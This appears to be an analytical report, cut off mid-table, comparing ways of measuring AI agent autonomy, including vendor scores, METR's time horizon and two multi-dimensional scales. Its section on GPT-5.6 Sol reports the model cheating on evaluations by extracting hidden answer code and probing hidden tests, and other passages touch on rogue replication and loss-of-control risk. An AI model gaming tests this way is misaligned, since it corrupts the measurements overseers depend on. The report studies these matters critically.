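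Experiments can show whether a measure responds to a change in the agent. *Wink* (2026) describes a live A/B test of a system that corrects coding agents when they go off course. With the system on, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session (p = 0.014), and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. This is some evidence that intervention counts respond to improvements in the agent. If tool calls fell along with tokens, the same improvement would have lowered GitKraken's score.

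### When the score becomes a target

GitKraken advises companies on how to raise the score, for example by training developers to give Claude a goal and let it run. It also claims that most productivity gains correlate with rising autonomy. VirtusLab suggests monthly targets, such as moving from 55% to 62%.

GitKraken says that asking Claude one question saves 5 minutes and a 30-minute agentic session saves 2 hours, but it gives no data or source for either figure. Its *Productivity Uplift* metric compares developers' output with an earlier period and between groups. GitKraken acknowledges that the result doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes, such as new hires.

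One of these comparisons sets "Power Users" against everyone else. According to GitKraken's *AI Tier*, output makes up 30% of the composite score that defines a Power User, and the Autonomy Score makes up 20%. Power Users would therefore tend to produce more partly by definition. Also, under the default settings, no part of the composite can exceed 75, so on the published formulas nobody can reach the 80 points that a Power User needs.

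GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect*, a study with the analytics company GitClear, has better evidence, but it grouped developers by how much they used AI, not by their Autonomy Scores. Heavy AI users were 4 to 14 times as active as non-users, a gap that GitKraken calls misleading because heavy users may be more senior or work at startups. Compared with their own output a year earlier, regular users improved by about 25% and non-users by 3%.

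More delegation may not always be more productive. Baumann and colleagues found that sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 5.5 minutes when a person and an agent both contributed. The agent-written code also introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. The sessions may have involved different tasks, so these figures don't show that delegation caused the differences.

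Rewarding AI activity can encourage unnecessary use. Some Amazon employees ran agents on unnecessary tasks to climb internal leaderboards that tracked token use, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, relaying Financial Times reporting. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reported that by July 2026 some companies' AI costs were rising without a similar rise in productivity.

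GitKraken's score is exposed to the same behaviour because it also counts activity. GitKraken argues that a single developer can't game its scores by sending endless prompts, since they are capped at the 90th percentile. The cap limits the gain, but developers below it can still raise their scores. If the threshold refers to calls, 18 calls count in full in one session but not at all when split evenly between two, so a developer could raise the score just by keeping a session open between tasks.

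VirtusLab warns that teams can inflate its score by assigning only simple tasks. If an agent completes 90% of simple tasks and 50% of complex ones without help, a team that assigns equal numbers of each scores 70%, while a team that assigns four simple tasks for every complex one scores 82%. Developers could also leave interventions out of the log, or merge flawed code and file the correction as a new task, so that one failure counts as two successes.

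Some ways of raising VirtusLab's score may improve the work without reducing human effort. VirtusLab recommends spending five minutes on a fuller task description so that the agent doesn't need to ask questions, and says this often adds 15 to 20 points. If the description replaces a single 30-second answer, the developer spends more time overall, but the score rises because it excludes work done before the task is assigned.

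With AX Metrics, the developer in the login example could score 30/2 = 15 instead of 10 by putting the request and the further detail in one message. Repairing the wrong file by hand without telling the agent would also give 15, although the developer would be doing more of the work. Asking the agent for frequent progress reports adds assistant messages. Dividing a job among several agents might do the same if the log includes their messages to one another. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which 2,801 human prompts led to 16,522 agent turns, about 6 per prompt, some of them consultations between agents.

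### Uses within one team

A team can use GitKraken's raw intensity, before division by the 90th percentile, to see whether developers run more long, tool-heavy sessions after a training course, but it shouldn't treat a rise as evidence of less supervision. GitKraken advises against using its scores in performance reviews and recommends looking at groups and trends.

VirtusLab's score comes closest to measuring independence, provided the team keeps one definition of an intervention and reports each type of task separately. The team should also separate tasks the agent never finished from those a person corrected. The log of interventions may be more useful than the percentage. For example, if most interventions on new features are answers to clarifying questions, the team knows its task descriptions need work.

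AX Metrics' ratio can track how much back-and-forth a team has with the same agent on similar tasks, as long as the team counts sessions with no human messages separately. If the ratio for routine bug fixes suddenly falls, reading a few sessions can show whether developers are correcting the agent more often or the agent is sending fewer messages.

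## METR's time horizon read as a measure of autonomy

VirtusLab's and AX Metrics' scores depend on how often developers choose to write to an agent or correct it. METR, an evaluation organization, removes that choice by giving an agent a task and not intervening until the agent submits an answer. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

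eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that METR's time horizon does not measure how long an agent runs. An agent might take six minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. The overnight agent in the earlier example ran for fourteen hours, but its time horizon could be ten minutes.

### From human times to a success curve

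*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all in software and AI research. One of the shortest is to identify the shell script among four files, which takes a person three seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded more than 800 of their attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR had no timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths. Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR converted the automatic scores into successes and failures.

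The time horizon uses task length as a proxy for difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the measure, argues that agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The data fit this idea fairly well, since average success rates fell as tasks got longer and the logarithm of human completion time accounted for about 80% of the variation.

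For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 0.5.

In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole curve relating success rate to task length, so they also give an estimated success rate for a one-hour task.

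1. A 27-minute task is log₂(289/27) ≈ 3.42 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.
2. A success rate of 80% corresponds to ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, so β ≈ 1.39/3.42 ≈ 0.405 per doubling.
3. A one-hour task is log₂(289/60) ≈ 2.27 doublings shorter than the horizon.
4. The estimate is therefore σ(0.405 × 2.27) = σ(0.92) ≈ 0.71.

The agent, whose 50% time horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, should complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and about 43% of eight-hour tasks, so success falls quite slowly with task length. It would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, though a reader might take the time horizon to mean that it is reliable on anything shorter.

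These values are no longer current. When METR (2026) introduced a new task suite in January, the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to about 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed, so any report of a time horizon needs to include the name of the task suite.

### Capability when nobody intervenes

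People understandably read METR's time horizon as a measure of autonomy. Kwa and colleagues describe the systems they test as autonomous agents and discuss what "increased autonomy" implies for dangerous capabilities. HCAST, their largest source of longer tasks, stands for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart online often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Replacing those workers suggests that AI could do their jobs autonomously.

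However, METR tests every agent without human help. This holds independence constant, so a difference between two time horizons reflects a difference in capability, meaning how much each agent can finish without help.

METR chooses the tools and the environment for its tests, so the time horizon doesn't measure what a customer will later permit the agent to do. Two agents that run the same model in the same software would have the same time horizon, even if only one of them could delete the customer database. The time horizon doesn't measure initiative either, because every run starts with an instruction.

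Actual use can look very different from the test. A median Claude Code turn of about 45 seconds is compatible with a horizon of several hours, since users can give a very capable agent a small task. METR saw a similar contrast inside Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Staff there had some of the most capable agents in the world, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they told METR research was advancing mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions.

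The ban on help also makes the time horizon a rather strict measure of capability. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model, and found that in 16 of them the agent had abandoned the task too early. A colleague telling the agent to keep going could turn some of these failures into successes, so the time horizon may underestimate what an agent can do with very light supervision.

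### Why capability might matter most for risk

METR has a good reason to leave permissions and supervision out of its time horizon, because they can change quickly. A company may give an agent new credentials, a user may switch on automatic approval, and a thief who copies a model will ignore the owner's rules. Someone assessing worst-case risk before release should therefore ask what the agent could do alone. On this view, the security officer and the manager in the earlier example are both describing temporary arrangements.

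METR uses time horizon as a measure of autonomy when it assesses risk. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. It was assessing two dangers, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. Both require long chains of work without human help, which is roughly what the time horizon test involves.

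The argument works better for low scores than for high ones. If a dangerous project would take experts several months and an agent usually fails at tasks that take them a day, the agent probably can't complete the project, whatever its permissions. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that harm is likely, because the outcome then depends on the agent's access, who is monitoring it and what it tends to do. METR (2026) takes a similar view in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR focused on capability because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, but it expects alignment (whether a model's aims match what people intend) to matter more as capabilities grow.

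An agent needs very little capability to cause some accidents. Deleting a customer database takes one command, which an expert could type in a few seconds. The risk of this kind of harm depends far more on a deployed agent's credentials than on whether its time horizon is one hour or ten.

The 50% success rate is also not obviously the right one for assessing risk. An attacker who can run an agent ten times and needs only one success would accept a 20% success rate, because ten independent attempts have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. The true chance is lower, since an agent that fails a task once will often fail again for the same reason. The December curve puts Opus 4.5's 20% horizon at about 52 hours, longer than any task in the original suite. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may instead need a 99% success rate. Kwa and colleagues say they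 can't confidently measure horizons at such high success rates with their limited set of tasks.

### Messy tasks, maintainers and real projects

The time horizon has more validity evidence than the agent scores in the earlier sections, but that evidence concerns capability rather than autonomy. It addresses whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty, and whether success on the test carries over to ordinary work.

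Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined human time as a measure of task difficulty, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was not much harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

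The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 lies inside this flat stretch, so the 71% estimate for a one-hour task is less certain than it appears. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. If he is right, a doubled time horizon means a doubled task length and doesn't show that the agent is twice as capable.

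Kwa and colleagues tested in several ways whether their results carry over to ordinary work. One was to score the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of a given length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves of the set. This supports the published growth rate more than the published horizons. An agent's horizon on messy work is probably shorter than its published one, but both may be growing at a similar pace.

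METR also recalculated horizons using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Growth was again exponential, but horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Part of the difference may come from the human completion times. The SWE-bench times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, and they seem to be especially low for the easiest tasks.

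In the third test, which used METR's own software repairs, contractors were less familiar with the code and took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. If the same ratios applied to Opus 4.5, its 289 minutes of contractor work would take a maintainer 16 to 58 minutes. A manager deciding whether to give an agent an afternoon of an experienced engineer's work should use the maintainer figures.

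Automatic scoring is another weak point, because code can pass its tests and still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the proposed changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests, citing code quality and violations of project conventions. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, no agent could succeed more than half the time at any length. The real effect is probably less extreme, since maintainers also reject some human work that passes its tests and may reject short repairs less often than long ones. But the time horizon still depends on who decides whether the work is finished.

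OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on its own research, comes closest to a test on real projects. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. METR's strictest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June was 11.3 hours, and the agents OpenAI used in October were probably at least as capable. If that time horizon carried over to OpenAI's research, agents should have completed well over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

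Agents' success depended on the type of work as well as its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single time horizon for all of this work would be too low for monitoring and too high for writing that code.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used these data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly mislead people about real work. By his calculation, agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI figure already allows for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible.

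Naam argues persuasively that the gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The benchmark figure in his comparison is extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR. He also acknowledges that specialists may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses to set task lengths. If they do, the gap at OpenAI would be much smaller, at about threefold, but still serious.

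OpenAI's figures may also partly reflect how independently the agents work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the successes as tasks completed without human intervention. If any intervention counts as a failure, an impatient researcher who steps in after ten minutes lowers the success rate of an agent that would have finished by itself. METR's test rules out such interventions, which is an advantage for measuring capability but also one reason the test doesn't resemble office work.

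### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Time horizon estimates became less precise as agents improved, because the suite has few very long tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) discusses the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses than those for short tasks. If an agent passes nearly every task in the suite, its results show that its horizon is long but are not enough to measure it precisely.

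GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than with any other public model it had run in the same agent software.

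| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model. The choice of rule can therefore change Sol's rank as well as its score.

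An agent's success rate can depend on how cheating is scored. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the five cheated attempts are discarded, which leaves three successes in five attempts.

More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't help choose between the rows, because each row fits a different construct. Counting cheating as failure suits a buyer who wants to know how often an agent delivers what was asked for, since an answer copied from a hidden file is worthless outside the test. The rule may be too harsh as a measure of what the agent *could* do, because an agent that takes a shortcut may still have been able to do the work.

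Discarding the attempts avoids that assumption but requires another, that the agent would have done about as well on the discarded tasks as on comparable ones where it didn't cheat. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are the ones it finds easier, and the estimate will be too high. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

If cheating counts as success, the time horizon measures whether the agent can reach the scored result by any available means. A safety team has some reason to care about this, because finding an unguarded route to a hidden answer takes skill that could be used against real safeguards. But 270 hours is a poor measure of that skill, because the human time for a task is the time to solve it properly, and a person who was allowed to copy the answer might need only ten minutes.

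Reporting a cheating rate alongside the time horizon would separate what an agent can do from how it behaves when it finds a loophole. METR believes that its prompts and the wording of task instructions also influence cheating. METR could rerun the same tasks with the loopholes closed. If Sol then solved most of them, the 11.3-hour figure would underestimate its capability, and if it failed them, the standard rule would be about right.

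### Longer tasks and human judges

METR's more recent work relies less on a single curve. In September 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research competition and a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, a narrower and more practical question than how autonomous the model is.

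In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

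These additions address a gap in the original suite, which left out most work that a program can't score. But the usefulness of a proposed evaluation is a matter of opinion, so METR now has to show that separate judges would agree, a difficulty that automatic scoring had avoided.

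## Scales that average many dimensions

METR's time horizon measures only capability, but two other proposals rate many properties of an AI system and average them. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates seven dimensions of self-directed behaviour. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) defines ten axes for placing systems between scripted software and artificial general intelligence (AGI).

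### Seven dimensions, scored at work and at rest

Presgraves, an independent researcher, argues that existing measures miss whether a system ever acts without being told to. A system could pass every capability test and still do nothing until someone wrote to it. His scale has six levels.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dormant | Does nothing without direct input |
| 1 | Responsive | Reacts only to explicit triggers |
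| 2 | Conditioned | Follows preset rules or schedules |
| 3 | Contextual | Adapts to its surroundings within limits |
| 4 | Self-directed | Starts activity from its internal state |
| 5 | Sovereign | Sets and revises its own goals |

A rater applies these levels to seven dimensions of a system: cognitive autonomy (thinking without a prompt), temporal persistence (memory and identity across sessions), environmental agency (noticing its surroundings and using tools), social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. Each level of each dimension has a yes-or-no test. For goal formation, a system reaches level 3 if it adapts its sub-goals to an objective someone assigned, and level 4 if it pursues long-term objectives of its own.

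Each dimension gets two ratings. The active rating covers tasks and conversations that a user started, and the idle rating (which Presgraves calls "ambient") covers the time between them. The first version of the scale had only one rating per dimension, so it gave high marks to agents that were resourceful during a task and did nothing afterwards. Presgraves now averages the seven active ratings into one composite and the seven idle ratings into another, and he never combines the two.

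### The test that removes all triggers

To get an idle rating of 4, a system must pass the "Idle-Gap Test", in which the rater looks at periods with no user prompt, scheduled job or outside event. Activity started by a schedule counts as level 2, and a response to an outside event counts as level 3. Only activity that continues after all the triggers are removed can reach level 4. The overnight agent from the earlier example gets no idle credit for its fourteen hours, because they were part of a task an engineer started.

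This test measures initiative, which the other scores in this report barely cover. It is also structured as an experiment, because it changes one thing and checks whether the behaviour persists.

Software usually runs because a clock triggers it, so Presgraves distinguishes a clock that acts as a rule from one that acts as a "substrate". A system that posts a quote every hour is following a rule. Activity can count as self-directed if the clock only supplies computing time, and the content comes from the system's internal state and isn't predictable from the rule.

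Suppose a developer schedules an agent to run every hour, gives it the notes from its last session and lets it do whatever seems worthwhile. The agent does nothing unless the schedule starts it, which suggests level 2. But its notes determine what it does each hour, which suggests level 4. Two raters who agree on all the facts about this agent could therefore score it two levels apart.

Predictability doesn't determine the rating either. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a daily digest written by a language model, yet a daily digest is one of the scale's examples of level 2. Raters also need some knowledge of how a system works to decide whether content comes from internal state, but Presgraves intends them to use the scale without access to the system's code or architecture.

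### One developer's ratings of six systems

Presgraves rated three agents that carry out tasks (Hermes, Manus and Claude Code), two consumer assistants and Airi, a companion program that runs continuously. Each cell below gives the active rating followed by the idle rating.

| Dimension | Airi | Hermes | Manus | Claude Code | Siri | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 4/4 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1/0 | 1/2 |
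| Temporal persistence | 4/4 | 2/2 | 2/1 | 1/0 | 2/2 | 2/1 |
| Environmental agency | 4/4 | 4/2 | 4/0 | 4/0 | 3/0 | 2/0 |
| Social agency | 4/4 | 1/1 | 1/0 | 1/0 | 1/0 | 1/1 |
| Creative agency | 4/4 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/0 | 1/2 |
| Self-awareness | 3/3 | 2/2 | 2/0 | 2/0 | 2/0 | 2/0 |
| Goal formation | 3/4 | 3/2 | 3/0 | 3/0 | 2/0 | 2/0 |
| **Active average** | 3.71 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 2.29 | 1.71 | 1.57 |
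| **Idle average** | 3.86 | 1.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

He concludes that today's task agents are quite autonomous during a task but almost inactive between tasks. The three task agents get all their idle points from scheduled work, such as Hermes's nightly self-improvement cycle. In his judgment, only Airi passes the Idle-Gap Test.

Presgraves developed Airi and was the only rater. He had used Airi for about eleven months but scored the other five mainly from documentation, published system prompts and product behaviour as of May 2026. He discloses all of this. But Airi's lead could reflect the program itself, his much richer evidence about it or his investment in it, and the ratings can't separate these explanations. The paper also gives no log or count from a trial with Airi's triggers removed.

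Presgraves, who develops Airi, re-scored all six systems on 7 July 2026. On 16 July he raised Airi's idle rating for goal formation from 3 to 4 because of features released in June, while the evidence for the other systems still ended in May. Before that change, Airi's idle average was 26/7 = 3.71, the same as its active average. His observation that only Airi scores higher when idle than when active therefore depends on this one revision.

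Some of the other ratings are also hard to match to the published tests. The three task agents get an active rating of 4 for environmental agency. The test for level 4 requires a system to monitor its environment and act on it "without task prompts", but the active rating covers work that a user requested. The evidence Presgraves cites, such as running code and directing sub-agents, fits level 3 better, because level 3 requires choosing tools to suit a task. He acknowledges that several active ratings of 4 rest on judgment because they have no equivalent of the Idle-Gap Test.

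### How far the averages move

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends checking how a composite score changes when its maker adds or drops indicators, rescales them differently, or changes the weights or the method of combining them. The handbook concerns rankings of countries, but this advice also applies to scores for AI agents.

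Excluding dimensions changes the results a great deal. Airi's active average is about 1.4 higher than Claude Code's, but the gap falls to about 0.3 (3.67 versus 3.33) if we keep only cognitive autonomy, environmental agency and goal formation, which have the most to do with carrying out work. Airi leads by 26 points to 16 across all seven dimensions, and nine points of its ten-point lead come from memory, social behaviour, creativity and self-awareness, which are natural strengths for a companion program.

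Airi's idle average depends on how a rater treats its clock. Airi combines a regular timer with interruptions triggered by its internal state. Presgraves says a rater who rejects his distinction between a substrate and a rule would cap the affected ratings at 2. If all six of Airi's idle ratings of 4 fell to 2, its idle average would drop from 3.86 to 2.14. Airi would still rank first, but its lead over Hermes would shrink from 2.0 to about 0.3.

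Changing the weights can't put Claude Code ahead of Airi on the active average, because Airi's rating is at least as high on every dimension. The ratings themselves are a bigger reason for doubt. If an independent rater marked Airi one level lower on every active dimension, it would average 2.71 and stay ahead. At two levels lower, it would average 1.71, the same as Siri. Only an independent rater can settle this, and Presgraves invites others to re-score the systems.

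### Why Siri outranks ChatGPT

Siri's active average is 1.71 and ChatGPT's is 1.57. They differ only on environmental agency, where Siri gets a 3 and ChatGPT a 2, and their ratings on the other six dimensions are identical. Presgraves gives Siri a 3 because it can act inside other apps and is aware of what is on the screen.

Much of this is authority, since Apple has built Siri into the phone and given it access that a separate chat service may lack. That access doesn't show that Siri works with less human direction. A rater who decided that ChatGPT chooses its tools to suit the task would also give it a 3, tying it with Siri.

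ChatGPT leads when idle, by 0.86 to 0.29, because it offers scheduled tasks and overnight research. Combining the two averages would put ChatGPT ahead if the idle average had more than 20% of the weight. Consumer assistants are idle for most of the day, so weighting the averages by time would reverse the assistants' order. Presgraves considers how to weight the two averages an open problem, which is a good reason not to combine them.

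### Whether the social dimensions belong

Social agency consists of contacting people unprompted, modelling their emotions and enforcing boundaries in a relationship. Contacting people unprompted is a form of initiative. Modelling emotions is a skill that an agent can have while doing only what its user says. Enforcing boundaries is harder to classify, because an agent that can refuse a request is in one sense more independent of its user, but its developer may have written the refusal rule.

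The case for including self-awareness is weaker. An agent that knows its own limits may ask for help sooner, which makes it less independent in practice. Self-awareness would belong in the score if autonomy meant the capacity to reflect on one's own aims, which is a respectable definition in moral philosophy, but a company deciding which agents need a human reviewer is using a different definition.

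The average is formative, meaning that the chosen dimensions define what it measures, so a poor choice of dimensions changes the construct itself. Presgraves says he developed the scale alongside the systems he first meant to score, and that high scores may partly reflect how well the scale matches those systems. He considers it a "structured descriptive framework" and not a validated instrument until somebody derives the dimensions from earlier theory and tests them on unrelated systems.

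### Scheduled work at opposite ends

Anthropic's study of tool calls gave automated health checks an average autonomy score of 8.0 out of 10. Under Presgraves's rules, work triggered by a schedule is level 2 on a scale that goes up to 5. His examples of level 2 include a scheduled reminder system, whereas the Anthropic study gave meeting reminders 7.6.

Different units can't explain this, because the two scales can also rank activities in different orders. Anthropic also reports a cluster of agents that monitor email and alert operators to urgent messages, with an average of 7.5, slightly below the health checks. If an arriving email triggers such an agent and the agent adapts its response to the message, the activity is level 3 on Presgraves's scale, above any scheduled check. The two clusters differ by only half a point, and nobody has applied both scales to the same records, so this reversal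 is a prediction that researchers could test.

The two scales define autonomy differently. Anthropic's judge seems to weigh the absence of people heavily, while Presgraves rates activity by what caused it to start. Better-trained raters wouldn't remove this difference, since both scales could work perfectly and still rate a scheduled health check very differently.

### Ten axes and five levels

Chojecki's Autonomous AI (AAI) scale converts performance on a set of tasks into ten scores between 0 and 1. The table gives his default weights and the minimum scores for the top three of his five levels.

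| Axis | What it measures | Weight | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Uninterrupted actions per task, up to a cap | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | Share of task families done well enough | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Planning | Depth of the plans it carries out | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Memory | Retention and retrieval over time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Tool economy | Range of tools, and success when they change | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
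| Self-revision | Gains from changes it makes to itself | 1.5 | Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Sociality | Gains from several agents or roles working together | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Embodiment | Reliable and safe physical action | 0.5 | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| World-model fidelity | Accuracy of its stated probabilities | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Economic throughput | Tasks per dollar at a set quality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

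The AAI-Index combines them in a weighted geometric mean:

C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

Each x is an axis score, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights, here 10. Chojecki also defines a self-improvement coefficient, κ, as the rise in the index per unit of resources the agent uses. The levels also have gates that a system must pass regardless of its index.

- **AAI-0, fixed automation.** Autonomy is at least 0.95 on scripted workflows, with almost no planning and no self-revision. Minor changes to the environment make the system fail.
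- **AAI-1, agentic language model.** Autonomy is at least 0.5 on bounded tasks and planning at least 0.3. The system uses three or more tools with at least 60% success under mild changes, and self-revision is still 0.
- **AAI-2, self-improving AI.** κ stays positive for seven days in at least one domain. The system also keeps at least 80% of its index for seven days as its environment changes, without human repairs.
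- **AAI-3, "baby AGI".** κ reaches a published threshold in several domains, and memory lasts through projects of at least 30 days. The system finds and installs a new kind of tool, and the resulting gain disappears when testers disable the tool.
- **AAI-4, full AGI.** The system matches human professionals in every family of tasks, keeps improving across domains and delivers whole projects at a cost competitive with expert teams.

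Chojecki later adds AAI-5 for superintelligence and proves that an AAI-3 system will reach it under certain conditions. One condition is that every axis below its threshold keeps rising by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources. A system that meets this condition must eventually cross the thresholds, so we can't tell from the theorem whether any real agent will.

The autonomy axis has only a tenth of the weight in the index. If an agent doubles its autonomy score from 0.5 to 1 and nothing else changes, its index rises by about 7% (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). The required autonomy score also falls from 0.95 at AAI-0 to 0.5 at AAI-1. A higher level therefore doesn't mean greater independence, and the index is closer to a measure of general usefulness.

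The autonomy axis is also flawed because it counts uninterrupted actions whether or not they accomplish anything. With a cap of 50 actions, an agent that takes 50 pointless actions scores 1 before rescaling, while an agent that finishes the same task in five scores 0.1.

### No real agents behind the numbers

Chojecki calls his paper theoretical and labels its one table of scores synthetic. The table describes four imaginary systems. The last column below shows the results of applying his formula to their axis scores, with the weights he recommends for software.

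| Imaginary system | Autonomy axis | Printed index | Index from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Agentic language model | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Self-improving agent | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Orchestrator | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The first two must get zero because their self-revision score is 0, which makes the whole product zero. The printed values for the other two are also too high. Chojecki describes the scores as averages over 100 simulated runs, but calculating the index for each run and then averaging would lower it, so this doesn't explain the high values.

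The formula gives every system at AAI-0 and AAI-1 an index of zero, because both levels require a self-revision score of 0. A customer service agent that handles thousands of requests alone but never modifies itself would get the same index as a simple script.

Chojecki asserts construct and external validity for his planned benchmark, OWA-Bench, because each of its task suites targets a particular property. For instance, ToolQuest would test whether an agent can find and combine unfamiliar tools, and ChangeSurf would test whether it can cope when a website changes. This is a reasonable argument about content, but he leaves the actual tasks to future papers, so there are no data yet on whether the scores work as intended.

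His plans for obtaining such data are better than those behind most autonomy scores. They include audits for hidden human help, statistics on how closely human judges agree, and a comparison of axis scores with tests of cognitive ability. To check whether an agent's own revision caused a gain, testers would undo the revision and see whether the gain vanished.

### What each averaging rule assumes

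Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on independence, planning and tool use, and 0.1 on memory. The table shows the result of three rules with equal weights, and what happens when one score changes.

| Rule | Original profile | Planning rises to 1.0 | Memory rises to 0.2 | Memory falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
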